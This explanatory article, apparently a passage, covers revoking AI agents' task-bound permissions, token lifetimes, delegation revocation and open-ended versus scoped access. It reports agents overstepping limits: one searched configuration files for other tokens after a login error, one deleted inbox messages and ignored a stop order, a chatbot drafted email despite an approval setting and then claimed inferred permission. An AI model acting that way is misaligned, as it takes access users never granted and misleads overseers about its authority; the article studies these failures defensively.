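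A pause doesn't extend the original approval, because the Mission's expiry date is fixed. If Alice suspends the reconciliation on 20 December and finishes her investigation on 5 January, she can't resume the reconciliation under the old Mission and has to approve a new one.

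## How quickly does the end of a task take effect?

Suppose Alice revokes the invoice Mission at 10:00:00, just after her agent has received a new five-minute token. The ERP system checks the token without contacting the authorisation server, so it will accept the token until it expires at 10:05:00. At two calls a second, the agent can make up to 600 more calls in those five minutes. If each call posted a $500 adjustment, the total would be $300,000.

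McGuinness accepts some delay in his Mission draft, an individual Internet-Draft and not an adopted standard (version 00, 6 July 2026, expiring on 7 January 2027). A token the agent already has can keep working after the Mission is revoked, for up to the token's full lifetime. An agent that makes 600 calls in one token lifetime could therefore make up to 600 calls after revocation. The average is 300 if the agent replaces each token only when it expires and the revocation comes at a random moment. Each helper has its own token, so ten helpers working at the same pace could make up to 6,000 calls between them.

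This delay matters when a task ends early, for example because the agent has finished or Alice suspects that something is wrong. It does not arise at the Mission's expiry date, because none of the server's tokens may outlast that date.

### What a faster cut-off costs

An organisation can reduce the delay by issuing shorter-lived tokens or by having the ERP system check each token's status. The table gives the arithmetic for one agent that makes two calls a second all day.

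| Arrangement | Most calls after revocation | Requests to the authorisation server per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no status check | 7,200 | 1 |
| Five-minute token, no status check | 600 | 12 |
| One-minute token, no status check | 120 | 60 |
| Ten-second token, no status check | 20 | 360 |
| Five-minute token, status check every 30 seconds | 60 | 132 |
| Five-minute token, status check on every call | None, apart from a call already in progress | 7,212 |

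The first reductions in token lifetime add few requests. Going from one hour to five minutes removes 6,600 possible calls for 11 extra requests an hour, while going from one minute to ten seconds removes only 100 calls for 300 extra requests an hour. Checking every call puts the most load on the authorisation server. With 1,000 such agents, the server would have to answer about 2,000 status checks a second, compared with three or four token requests a second if it relied on five-minute tokens alone.

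Faster cut-off also makes the agents depend more on the authorisation server. If that server fails for two minutes, an agent whose token has three minutes left can keep working. With ten-second tokens, every agent would stop within ten seconds. With a check on every call, the ERP system would have to refuse all requests during the failure or accept them unchecked, and the second choice would give an attacker a reason to disable the server.

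With shorter-lived tokens, an agent also reaches a Mission's limit on the number of tokens issued sooner. If each token lasts one minute, Alice's 200 tokens would give the agent 3 hours and 20 minutes of access, a fifth of what five-minute tokens allow. To keep the same access time, she would have to approve a limit of 1,000 tokens.

It makes sense to reserve the extra checks for the actions that could do the most damage. Kumar (2026) takes this approach in *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)*, and recommends a maximum token lifetime of one hour for actions such as payments and sending email, eight hours for ordinary tasks, and 24 hours for long-running background agents. At two calls a second, a 24-hour token without status checks would allow up to 172,800 calls after revocation. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not an adopted standard, and version 01, from March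 2026, expired on 3 September.

For payments and other high-stakes actions, Kumar therefore wants the service to check with the authorisation server whether someone has revoked the token. A service may reuse an answer for up to 300 seconds, and doing so for the full time would again allow the 600 calls. Two of his rules also conflict. He recommends a check each time an agent uses a high-stakes token, but he also requires the server to report a token as invalid if a service submits it for checking more than once. Taken literally, these rules would make a one-hour payment token fail on its second payment.

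### How a resource server finds out

The authorisation server can refuse to issue or refresh tokens without the ERP system's cooperation. McGuinness requires the server to check the Mission's state and issue the token in a single operation, so an agent can't get a new token while a revocation is taking effect. For tokens already in use, the ERP system needs some other source of information.

*Token introspection*, a published OAuth standard (RFC 7662), lets a resource server ask the authorisation server about a particular token. An ordinary server would report Alice's token as active until 10:05:00, because she revoked the Mission and not the token. Under McGuinness's rule, the server may report a token as active only if both the token and its Mission are valid. After Alice's revocation, the ERP system would receive a response like this:

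```json
{
  "active": false,
  "mission": {
    "id": "msn_8RfX2Lqv...",
    "state": "revoked"
  }
}
```

The `state` field lets the ERP system distinguish an ended task from a faulty token. RFC 7662 advises servers not to disclose details about inactive tokens, so McGuinness allows the server to return this field only to callers entitled to it, such as the system the server issued the token for. He makes introspection optional, so an organisation that needs a fast cut-off has to confirm that its authorisation server offers it and that its ERP system uses it.

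A *status list* avoids a separate query for each token. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) gives each token a position in a list of bits, and the bit at that position shows whether the token is valid. The issuer compresses and signs the list, and the ERP system downloads it and can look up any number of tokens in it. A list for a million tokens, with one bit each, is 125 kilobytes before compression. The issuer also doesn't learn which token the ERP system is checking. Of the Internet-Drafts discussed here, only this one has working-group and IETF approval. Version 21, dated 21 June 2026, is in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a proposed standard.

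The delay depends on how often the issuer updates the list and how long the ERP system keeps its copy. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every minute and sets the `ttl` field, the suggested wait before checking for an update, to 60 seconds. The ERP system downloads the 10:00:00 list at 10:00:59 and keeps it for a minute. If Alice revokes a token at 10:00:01, the change appears in the 10:01:00 list, but the ERP system doesn't download that list until 10:01:59. The agent can make about 236 calls in those 118 seconds. Looker and colleagues recommend this way of caching because it spreads out the downloads. For critical uses, they describe an alternative that counts the 60 seconds from the list's creation, which would roughly halve the delay here.

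Status lists don't fit Missions perfectly because they describe tokens, and McGuinness notes that ending a Mission doesn't revoke its individual tokens. A server that used both would have to find every live token for Alice's task and mark it as invalid. Every five-minute token would also need its own place in a list, so 1,000 busy agents would use 12,000 places an hour. Status lists are more attractive for tokens that last hours or days, because waiting for those to expire is a poor alternative.

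A server can also send a notice as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets organisations' systems exchange security notices. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, known as CAEP (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, August 2025), defines types of notice that a receiver can use to reduce the access of people, automated users, devices, sessions or applications. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, July 2026) sets out what different products need to support to exchange these notices. It is still a draft (version 01), and its main use cases concern authenticated sessions.

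An agent could work on ten Missions in one session, and ending the session would stop all ten. McGuinness's core draft doesn't define a notice for changes in a Mission's state and leaves this to a companion, Mission Lifecycle Signals. With such a notice, the ERP system could block Alice's Mission within seconds and would only have to keep the block for five minutes, until the last token expired. If the notice got lost, the ERP system would carry on as before, so short-lived tokens are still necessary as a fallback.

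### Taking authority back from helpers

Ending the whole Mission also stops new tokens for every helper. It is harder to withdraw one delegation while the rest of the work continues.

Kumar uses *cascade revocation*. Each helper's grant records the grant it came from, and revoking one grant must also revoke every grant below it in the same operation. He recommends a single database transaction, so that no helper keeps valid authority while the server revokes the others. This is feasible partly because one server holds all the records, as it accepts only helpers that belong to the same developer. Services that check tokens offline will still accept a helper's token for a while after it is revoked.

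A cascade works well if each helper gets its authority from only one agent. Suppose instead that Alice has an invoice agent and an audit agent, and both use the same document reader, which in turn uses a translator:

```text
              Alice
             /     \
  invoice agent   audit agent
             \     /
             reader
                |
            translator
```

If the invoice agent no longer needs the reader, an ordinary cascade would start at the reader and remove its access and the translator's. The audit agent would lose two helpers that it still needs. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking the link between two agents instead. An agent loses authority only if every path from it back to Alice used that link:

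```text
agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without the link)
```

Here, `reach(G)` is the set of agents connected to Alice by a chain of valid delegations, and the backslash means "except those in". The two methods give these results:

| Link or links removed | Cascade from the helper | VERA |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent to reader | Reader and translator lose authority | Nobody loses authority |
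| Audit agent to reader | Reader and translator lose authority | Nobody loses authority |
| Both links to the reader | Reader and translator lose authority | Reader and translator lose authority |
| Reader to translator | Translator loses authority | Translator loses authority |

When both links end together, software must remove both before it calculates which agents still have authority. If it checks each link separately against the original graph, neither removal appears to affect anybody, so the reader and translator keep authority that no one has granted. In 39,991 trials on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that checking the links separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

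The diagram assumes that both agents gave the reader the same permission. If the invoice agent gave it access to invoices and the audit agent gave it access to contracts, the reader should lose only its access to invoices, so software has to trace each permission separately. Even when the permissions are identical, the reader should stop working for the invoice agent. VERA determines whether the reader still has authority, but not which task the reader is using it for. The formula also assumes that either delegation is enough. If the reader needed approval from both agents, losing either approval should end its access.

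Other organisations can use signed evidence to check a revocation. The reader's organisation signs a list of every delegation the reader has accepted. Anyone who claims that the reader has lost its authority must account for every delegation on the list, so they can't leave out the one that the audit agent made. This relies on organisations not signing false lists.

Liu and colleagues tested VERA with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. When they removed links one at a time, an ordinary cascade identified the right agents in only 35.7% of 1,960 cases. VERA was right every time, but its own formula defined the right answer. The signature tests are more informative. The software rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers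 and all 260 attempts to hide a link. The researchers created the workflows themselves, so the results don't show how often companies' agents receive authority from more than one other agent.

### When another organisation issues the tokens

Suppose Alice's invoice agent needs records from a supplier with its own authorisation server. The supplier's server accepts the Mission and issues tokens for the supplier's systems. Alice's company can't see those tokens or count them towards the Mission's limit.

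The supplier's systems also can't learn the Mission's state from their own authorisation server, because McGuinness allows only the server that holds the Mission to report it. When Alice revokes the Mission, her company can refuse another handover, but the supplier has to learn of this separately before it can stop issuing its own tokens.

The two delays add up. Liu and colleagues leave delivery of revocations outside VERA, but they suggest a way to budget for the delay:

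```text
possible calls = calls per second × (token lifetime + delivery delay)
```

If news of the revocation takes 30 seconds to arrive, the supplier could issue one last five-minute token just before then, and the agent could make up to 660 calls after the revocation. If the news never arrives, the delay depends on how long the supplier may keep issuing tokens from the original handover. McGuinness leaves that limit to his cross-domain companion document.

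The supplier could ask Alice's company about the Mission before every call. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues against depending on this because it would slow each request, make the supplier's service depend on another company's server, and show Alice's company when and where its agent was active. His document is an individual Internet-Draft that lists requirements and proposes no protocol (version 02, August 2026, expiring on 4 March 2027).

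Reece requires any solution to let the supplier decide without such a call, and to provide revocation information that the supplier can verify offline, with a limit on its age. He acknowledges that these requirements are in tension, since information stored in advance is always somewhat out of date. He proposes making the age explicit and having the supplier fail safe when the information is too old.

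For example, the supplier could accept information up to ten minutes old when the agent reads a price list, but require information less than a minute old when the agent places an order. An attacker who blocked the updates would then stop the orders rather than prolong the agent's access. A network failure would also stop legitimate orders, but for expensive or irreversible actions that is better than letting the agent keep its access for too long.

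A signed status list could meet much of this requirement, because it works offline and can carry an expiry time after which the supplier must not rely on the list. The supplier would have to keep checking the entry for the credential it originally received from Alice's company, because it couldn't learn that Alice had ended the task by checking only its own tokens.

### What happens to half-finished work?

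The faster an agent loses its authority, the more likely it is to stop partway through its work. For example, Alice might revoke the Mission after the agent has cancelled a journal entry but before it has posted the replacement. If the agent's token has three minutes left, it can probably finish, but if the ERP system checks the Mission on every call, the replacement fails. The remaining token time isn't a dependable grace period, since the token might equally have had two seconds left.

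Within one system, a *database transaction* can solve this. The agent sends the cancellation and the replacement as a single request, and the ERP system carries out both or neither. It checks the agent's authority before it starts, so a revocation can't leave one change without the other. The ERP system must support this itself, because an authorisation server can't add it from outside.

An airline and a hotel can't normally share a transaction. If Alice cancels a holiday after the agent has paid for the flight but before it has booked the hotel, someone has to take a *compensating action* to offset the earlier one, such as cancelling the flight for a refund. The agent lost the authority to do this when Alice cancelled the holiday.

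The protocols offer little help with interrupted work. Revoking a Mission doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and neither does cancelling a task in A2A or MCP. McGuinness's core draft doesn't define a safe stopping point or a permission for cleaning up. Kumar requires the log of an agent's actions to remain available after revocation, which would help a person work out where the agent stopped, but his revocation rules don't cover repairing the result. VERA specifies who loses authority but leaves interrupted work to others, and none of Reece's ten requirements covers it.

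Some work may not have started when authority ends. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that a withdrawn approval can invalidate a message still waiting in a queue. If the agent schedules a noon payment at 09:59 and the bank checks the token only then, revoking the Mission at 10:00 won't stop the payment, however short the token's lifetime is, so the bank needs to check again at noon.

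According to the same survey, a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the connection fails while the agent is paying for the flight, whoever takes over should ask the airline whether the payment went through before paying again or requesting a refund. For actions that need a person's approval at the last moment, Reece would make each approval valid for only one action, so a retry couldn't use it to pay twice.

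An organisation can prepare by scheduling the steps that are hard to reverse last. The agent could place temporary holds on the flight and the hotel, then pay once both are available. If Alice cancelled before payment, the holds would lapse. She could also approve a second, narrower Mission that allows the agent to cancel the holiday's bookings but not make new ones. McGuinness's shared constraints can't express "bookings made under this Mission", so the airline and hotel would have to agree on a constraint of their own.

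Who should clean up after the task depends on why Alice ended it. If she has changed her mind about the holiday, the same agent can reasonably cancel the bookings. If she suspects that an attacker controls the agent, she should give the clean-up to a person or a different agent, because an attacker with permission to cancel bookings could do more damage.

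## How do task-bound permissions compare with open-ended ones?

Alice can end her agent's authority by revoking a Mission only if that authority came from the Mission. Many agents instead work under an *open-ended permission*, which belongs to an agent or an account and has no end condition tied to a task. The permission still applies when the next task starts, so nobody has to approve anything again.

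### Open-ended permissions in use

The simplest open-ended permission is a standing API key, a secret string that a program attaches to its requests. A service accepts the key from anyone who holds it, so it can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one, as Surapani and colleagues point out. A key typically covers a whole account or service, and companies revoke keys by hand and irregularly.

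Several programs often share a *service account*, which belongs to software rather than to a person. If a reporting agent, a nightly backup and an old script share one, the account needs the permissions all three require, and each program gets the full set. Surapani and colleagues also describe *shadow agents*, which nobody in the organisation has registered and which run on borrowed keys or an employee's own access. The service's log may then contain only a generic key.

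A broad OAuth scope with a refresh token is an improvement because it identifies the user and the agent. But the access still outlasts the task, as it did after Alice's $100 payment to Bob.

Users also create open-ended permissions when they choose "always allow" to stop a program from asking again. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no setting for withdrawing access to a folder once the user had granted it. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when reopened from the app's history. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, by contrast, had no way to approve an action in advance. These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date.

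### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents write software and run commands on the user's computer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can choose how much to supervise:

| Mode or setting | Who decides on an action | What remains for the next task |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user, at each prompt | Nothing, unless the user saves a rule |
| Always-allow rule | Software that matches the command to the rule | The rule, which stays in a settings file |
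| Bypass mode | Nobody | Full access, for as long as the mode is on |
| Auto mode | A second AI model that checks the action | Any narrow rules the user has saved |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a manual setting, then the default, that requires approval for every file write and shell command. This makes it hard to leave the agent alone with a large task. Some developers turn off the checks with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

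An always-allow rule can be much broader than it looks. For example, `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program, which can do nearly anything the user can. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode sets such rules aside because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the model that checks the agent's actions. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.

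Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar setting that was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it. When turned on, it applied to every tool in the session, and users couldn't exclude individual tools.

Auto mode compares actions with the user's request, but it isn't a task-bound permission because the agent still has the same access to the computer. If the checking model wrongly approves a command, nothing will stop it unless the user has set up a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what the agent can reach.

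### Explicit or implicit, scoped or unscoped

Surapani and colleagues classify delegation in two ways. It is *explicit* if it produces something that software can check, such as a token, and *implicit* if the agent infers its authority from an instruction or the session. It is *scoped* if it limits things such as resources, operations, time or purpose, and *unscoped* if the agent can reuse the authority for any task. Applied to systems already described, the classification gives:

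| | Scoped | Unscoped |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | A Mission with narrow entries | A standing key, or a rule that allows every shell command |
| **Implicit** | Auto mode's judgement of which deletions "clean up my branches" covers | An agent that uses any credential it can find to get a result |

Surapani and colleagues want agents to move towards explicit, scoped delegation, but real products can mix explicit and implicit permission. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", which looked like an explicit control. The chatbot still created an email draft without asking, and later claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt.

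An agent can also end up using a standing key that nobody meant it to have. In an incident that Anthropic describes, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Someone had presumably created each token for a particular purpose, but it would have worked for any purpose.

The classification is less useful for judging how long authority lasts. A `files.read` scope, for example, is scoped by operation but not by time.

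### One supplier report under four models

Suppose that on 1 October Alice asks an agent to report on how reliably a parts supplier has delivered this year. The agent needs the supplier's orders and delivery records, and has to save the report in a shared folder. Partway through, it discovers that it also needs the quality-inspection records. It finishes on 2 October. Her company could authorise the work in four ways:

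- **Standing key:** The agent uses a key for a shared account that can read and change everything in the purchasing and document systems.
- **Broad scope:** Alice approves `suppliers.read` and `documents.write`, and the agent receives a refresh token.
- **Structured permission:** Alice approves entries that name the supplier, the year, the types of record and the folder. The inspection records need a second approval.
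- **Approved-task record:** The same entries belong to a Mission that expires on 9 October. The inspection records need a new Mission with the same expiry date, because an approved Mission can't be widened.

*Illustration only: an invented case whose results follow from these assumptions, not from measurements.*

| Model | What the agent could still do on 2 November | Approvals Alice gave | What a log would show |
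|---|---|---|---|
| Standing key | Read and change every supplier's records and all documents | 0 | The shared account and its calls |
| Broad scope | Read every supplier's records and change any document Alice can edit, if the refresh token still works | 1 | Alice, the agent and its calls |
| Structured permission | Read this supplier's records and change files in one folder, if the refresh token still works | 2 | Alice, the agent, its calls and the limits on them |
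| Approved-task record | Nothing under these approvals | 2 | The same, plus identifiers that link the calls to the approved work |

The log entries assume that each service records the details in the token.

Most of the reduction in leftover authority comes from the structured entries, which cut the agent's reach from every supplier to one. The Mission removes the rest on 9 October, but only because someone chose an end date soon after the work was likely to finish. The agent could still have used its authority between 2 and 9 October. A company could get the same cut-off by giving the structured permission a refresh token that expires on 9 October. The Mission's only other advantages would then be its link to the approved task and a single record to revoke.

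The narrower models also require more approvals from Alice. If she needed a similar report on a different supplier every week, she would give two approvals per report, or 104 a year, compared with one for the broad scope.

### The closest experiment

No study appears to run the same workload under all four models. The nearest comparison, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), tested ways of supervising an agent rather than types of credential. Its 113 participants, none of whom had a professional software background, all supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

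One group approved or refused each action, and another left the decisions to an AI model. A third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 14.5 points less than the AI model. Yan's counts imply that standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach and individual approval roughly 60%.

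The experiment provides little evidence about standing permissions that never prompt the user, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. This suggests that people who can settle a question in advance often put it off, then approve the action when prompted. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once setup time was included.

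Michael and Roesner also mention Janus, a testbed that Brigham and colleagues built to compare permission designs on security and ease of use. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends recording the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as what the agent did. A comparison of all four models would have to do the same, because an ordinary test of an agent's behaviour can miss those effects. On 2 November, for example, Alice's agent may be doing nothing under any of the four models, but the standing key would still let it change every supplier's records.

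### The case for open-ended permission

Some work, such as watching for late deliveries, has no natural end, so any expiry date for the agent's permission is arbitrary. If the permission lapses during a holiday, the company may miss the alert it set up the agent to send. For a read-only monitor, a lapse could easily do more damage than a permission that lasts too long.

Other work has an end, but nobody can list at the start all the access it will require, as with the picnic that Alice asked her assistant to plan. Alice can approve access to the inspection records on a weekday afternoon. But if an agent is tracing a fault in a factory system at 3 a.m., the person who could approve access to the next log file may be asleep, and the delay may be expensive.

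Open-ended permissions are also easy to set up, since an administrator can create a key in minutes. A task record requires an authorisation server that supports it, services that can enforce its entries, and someone to choose the limits. A small company whose only agent reads a public price list would gain very little from task-bound permissions.

Strict rules can make an organisation less safe if employees avoid them. Surapani and colleagues strongly favour narrow delegation, but they warn that heavyweight governance drives people to create agents in secret. They conclude that the approved route has to be easier than the unapproved one. Otherwise, a company might have excellent Missions for its registered agents while several unregistered ones run on copied keys.

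### How often do people approve without reading?

The remaining argument for open-ended permission is that constant prompts don't provide much control. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported a figure of 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything.

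A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

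These results come from Anthropic, which makes auto mode, and they supported its decision to make that mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers on their own projects. Yan's results imply a far higher rate of 60% for individual approval, but those participants saw only 18 prompts about everyday matters such as spending and deletion. The two experiments are too different to give a general rate at which people catch bad requests. The decline within Anthropic's sessions is more informative than the headline figure, because it suggests that each extra prompt makes later ones less useful.

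Independent surveys, which rely on self-reports, also find a lot of inattention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then asked another 107 about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

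*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. Heavier use of agents might explain both their awareness and their unreviewed approvals, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make people read approval prompts.

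Users can read a permission prompt and still not know what they are authorising. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

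All this is a strong argument against asking about every action, but a weaker one against task-bound permission, which asks Alice twice in the supplier example however many records the agent reads. A badly designed system, though, could ask her again for each small change. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many such requests lead people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, which would bring back the open-ended access the system was meant to replace.

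### Fewer prompts without permanent access

Monitoring can use a *recurring approval*. If the delivery monitor's permission lasts a month, Alice approves it 12 times a year, and a forgotten agent loses access within a month. The company should warn her before the permission lapses, and the renewal screen could show which records the agent has used. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, so the software shouldn't treat 12 renewals as a reason to stop requiring them.

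The monitor could keep a renewable read-only permission, and each complaint to a supplier could be a separate task with its own approval, so the monitor wouldn't need permanent permission to act on what it finds. People would probably accept this division easily, since 98.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more comfortable granting read-only access. As with the confidential contracts, the monitor shouldn't also be able to send messages outside the company.

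For shorter work, the permission can last for one session, as in MiniScope. This avoids repeated prompts within the session, but the agent's access ends only if the session really closes. That can fail to happen, as with the Cowork sessions that regained their folder access when reopened.

Another option is for the user to approve the plan and be interrupted only when the agent departs from it. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people pay more attention to plans. But they may reject many plans because they dislike the technical approach, not because they noticed a risk.

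Surapani and colleagues propose using risk to decide when to interrupt. An agent could make low-risk reads with a narrow token and a log, the service would check medium-risk operations, and a person would reapprove payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. They also want the approval prompt to show the operation, its target, the data involved and what influenced the request, and to let the user narrow the request as well as accept or refuse it.

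Auto mode reduces interruptions further by returning a blocked action to the agent, which can then look for a safer method. It escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code, for instance, hasn't clearly authorised it to overwrite the code's history.

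A task record could reduce this kind of mistake. The checking model has to find consent in a conversation, whereas a list of approved actions would settle many of the same cases. The list wouldn't help with an action that Alice had approved in general but wouldn't want in this situation, so an organisation might reasonably use both the list and the checking model.

### How much excess permission do deployed agents have?

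Researchers have found many examples of excess permission but haven't reliably measured how common it is. The MiniScope tests found it in six real connectors. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Bühler and colleagues showing that MCP servers frequently run with broad access to their host computers, but don't give a percentage. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* can't be used to calculate a rate either, because they leave out the many sessions nobody reported.

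Research prototypes have a related weakness. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after first setting it. Two of those six allowed changes only between sessions, so a user who noticed a problem partway through a long session would have to end the session before changing the permission.

The largest figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product they describe, so they warrant some caution. Anthropic says that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an always-allow rule for shell commands. It also says that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether these two percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule, so the share of active users with a very broad rule could be about 24% or about 48%. A quarter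 of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Even these figures measure how broad permissions are, not how far they exceed what the task needs. Someone who lets an agent run any Python program inside a well-isolated sandbox may be taking little risk. To measure the excess, researchers would have to compare the permissions agents hold with those their tasks use, and keep checking after the tasks finish.

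### The case for limits outside the model

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. The Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, linked the decision to tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

An instruction is often the only limit on an open-ended permission. If an agent has a key to every supplier's records but doesn't reliably respect its scope, it may open the ones it was told to leave alone. Yan describes a similar failure in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

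A spending limit enforced by a purchasing system or booking service doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Surapani and colleagues accept that training can reduce the unauthorised actions a model attempts, but they argue against relying on it because it makes compliance likely without guaranteeing it and produces no record of a policy decision that an auditor can inspect. They add that training rewards the model for meeting a measurable goal, which may differ from what the designers intended. They would therefore use the model's restraint to reduce bad requests and leave the final decision to separate software.

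The Astra finding counts most heavily against broad access that relies on instructions to limit what the agent does. It doesn't show that every permission has to be tied to a task. A read-only key for one supplier, for example, is open-ended, but its limits are also enforced outside the model.

### How a task-bound grant becomes open-ended

A Mission can have a clear approver, valid hashes and a complete log, and still give an agent almost permanent access. Suppose Alice gets tired of approving weekly reports and approves a Mission to "handle supplier matters" that covers every supplier and expires at the end of 2027. Unless company policy rejects such a broad goal or distant date, the agent has much the same authority as it would under the broad scope. The log would link the agent's calls to a Mission, but someone reading it would learn little about why the agent made them.

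A narrow Mission can have a similar problem while it is active. On 3 October, a colleague might ask Alice's agent whether the supplier charges too much. The agent can answer using the authority it still has from the delivery report, because the purchasing system checks which records the agent requests, not why they are needed. The log would then attribute the new work to Alice's report, which is worse for an auditor than a log that doesn't name a task. To prevent this, the software that runs the agent has to keep each task's credentials separate and choose among them, rather than leave the choice to the model.

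An agent's authority can also grow without a new approval. Surapani and colleagues call this *tool-set drift*, and give the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email or payments. A Mission's fixed list of permissions prevents the most obvious version, but an entry for a family of actions can still expand. If Alice approved `suppliers.*` when the purchasing system could only read and annotate supplier records, and the system later added `suppliers.delete`, the entry would cover deletion too. The hash would still match, because the text of the entry hadn't changed. Listing each action separately avoids this, but requires another approval whenever the agent needs a new action.
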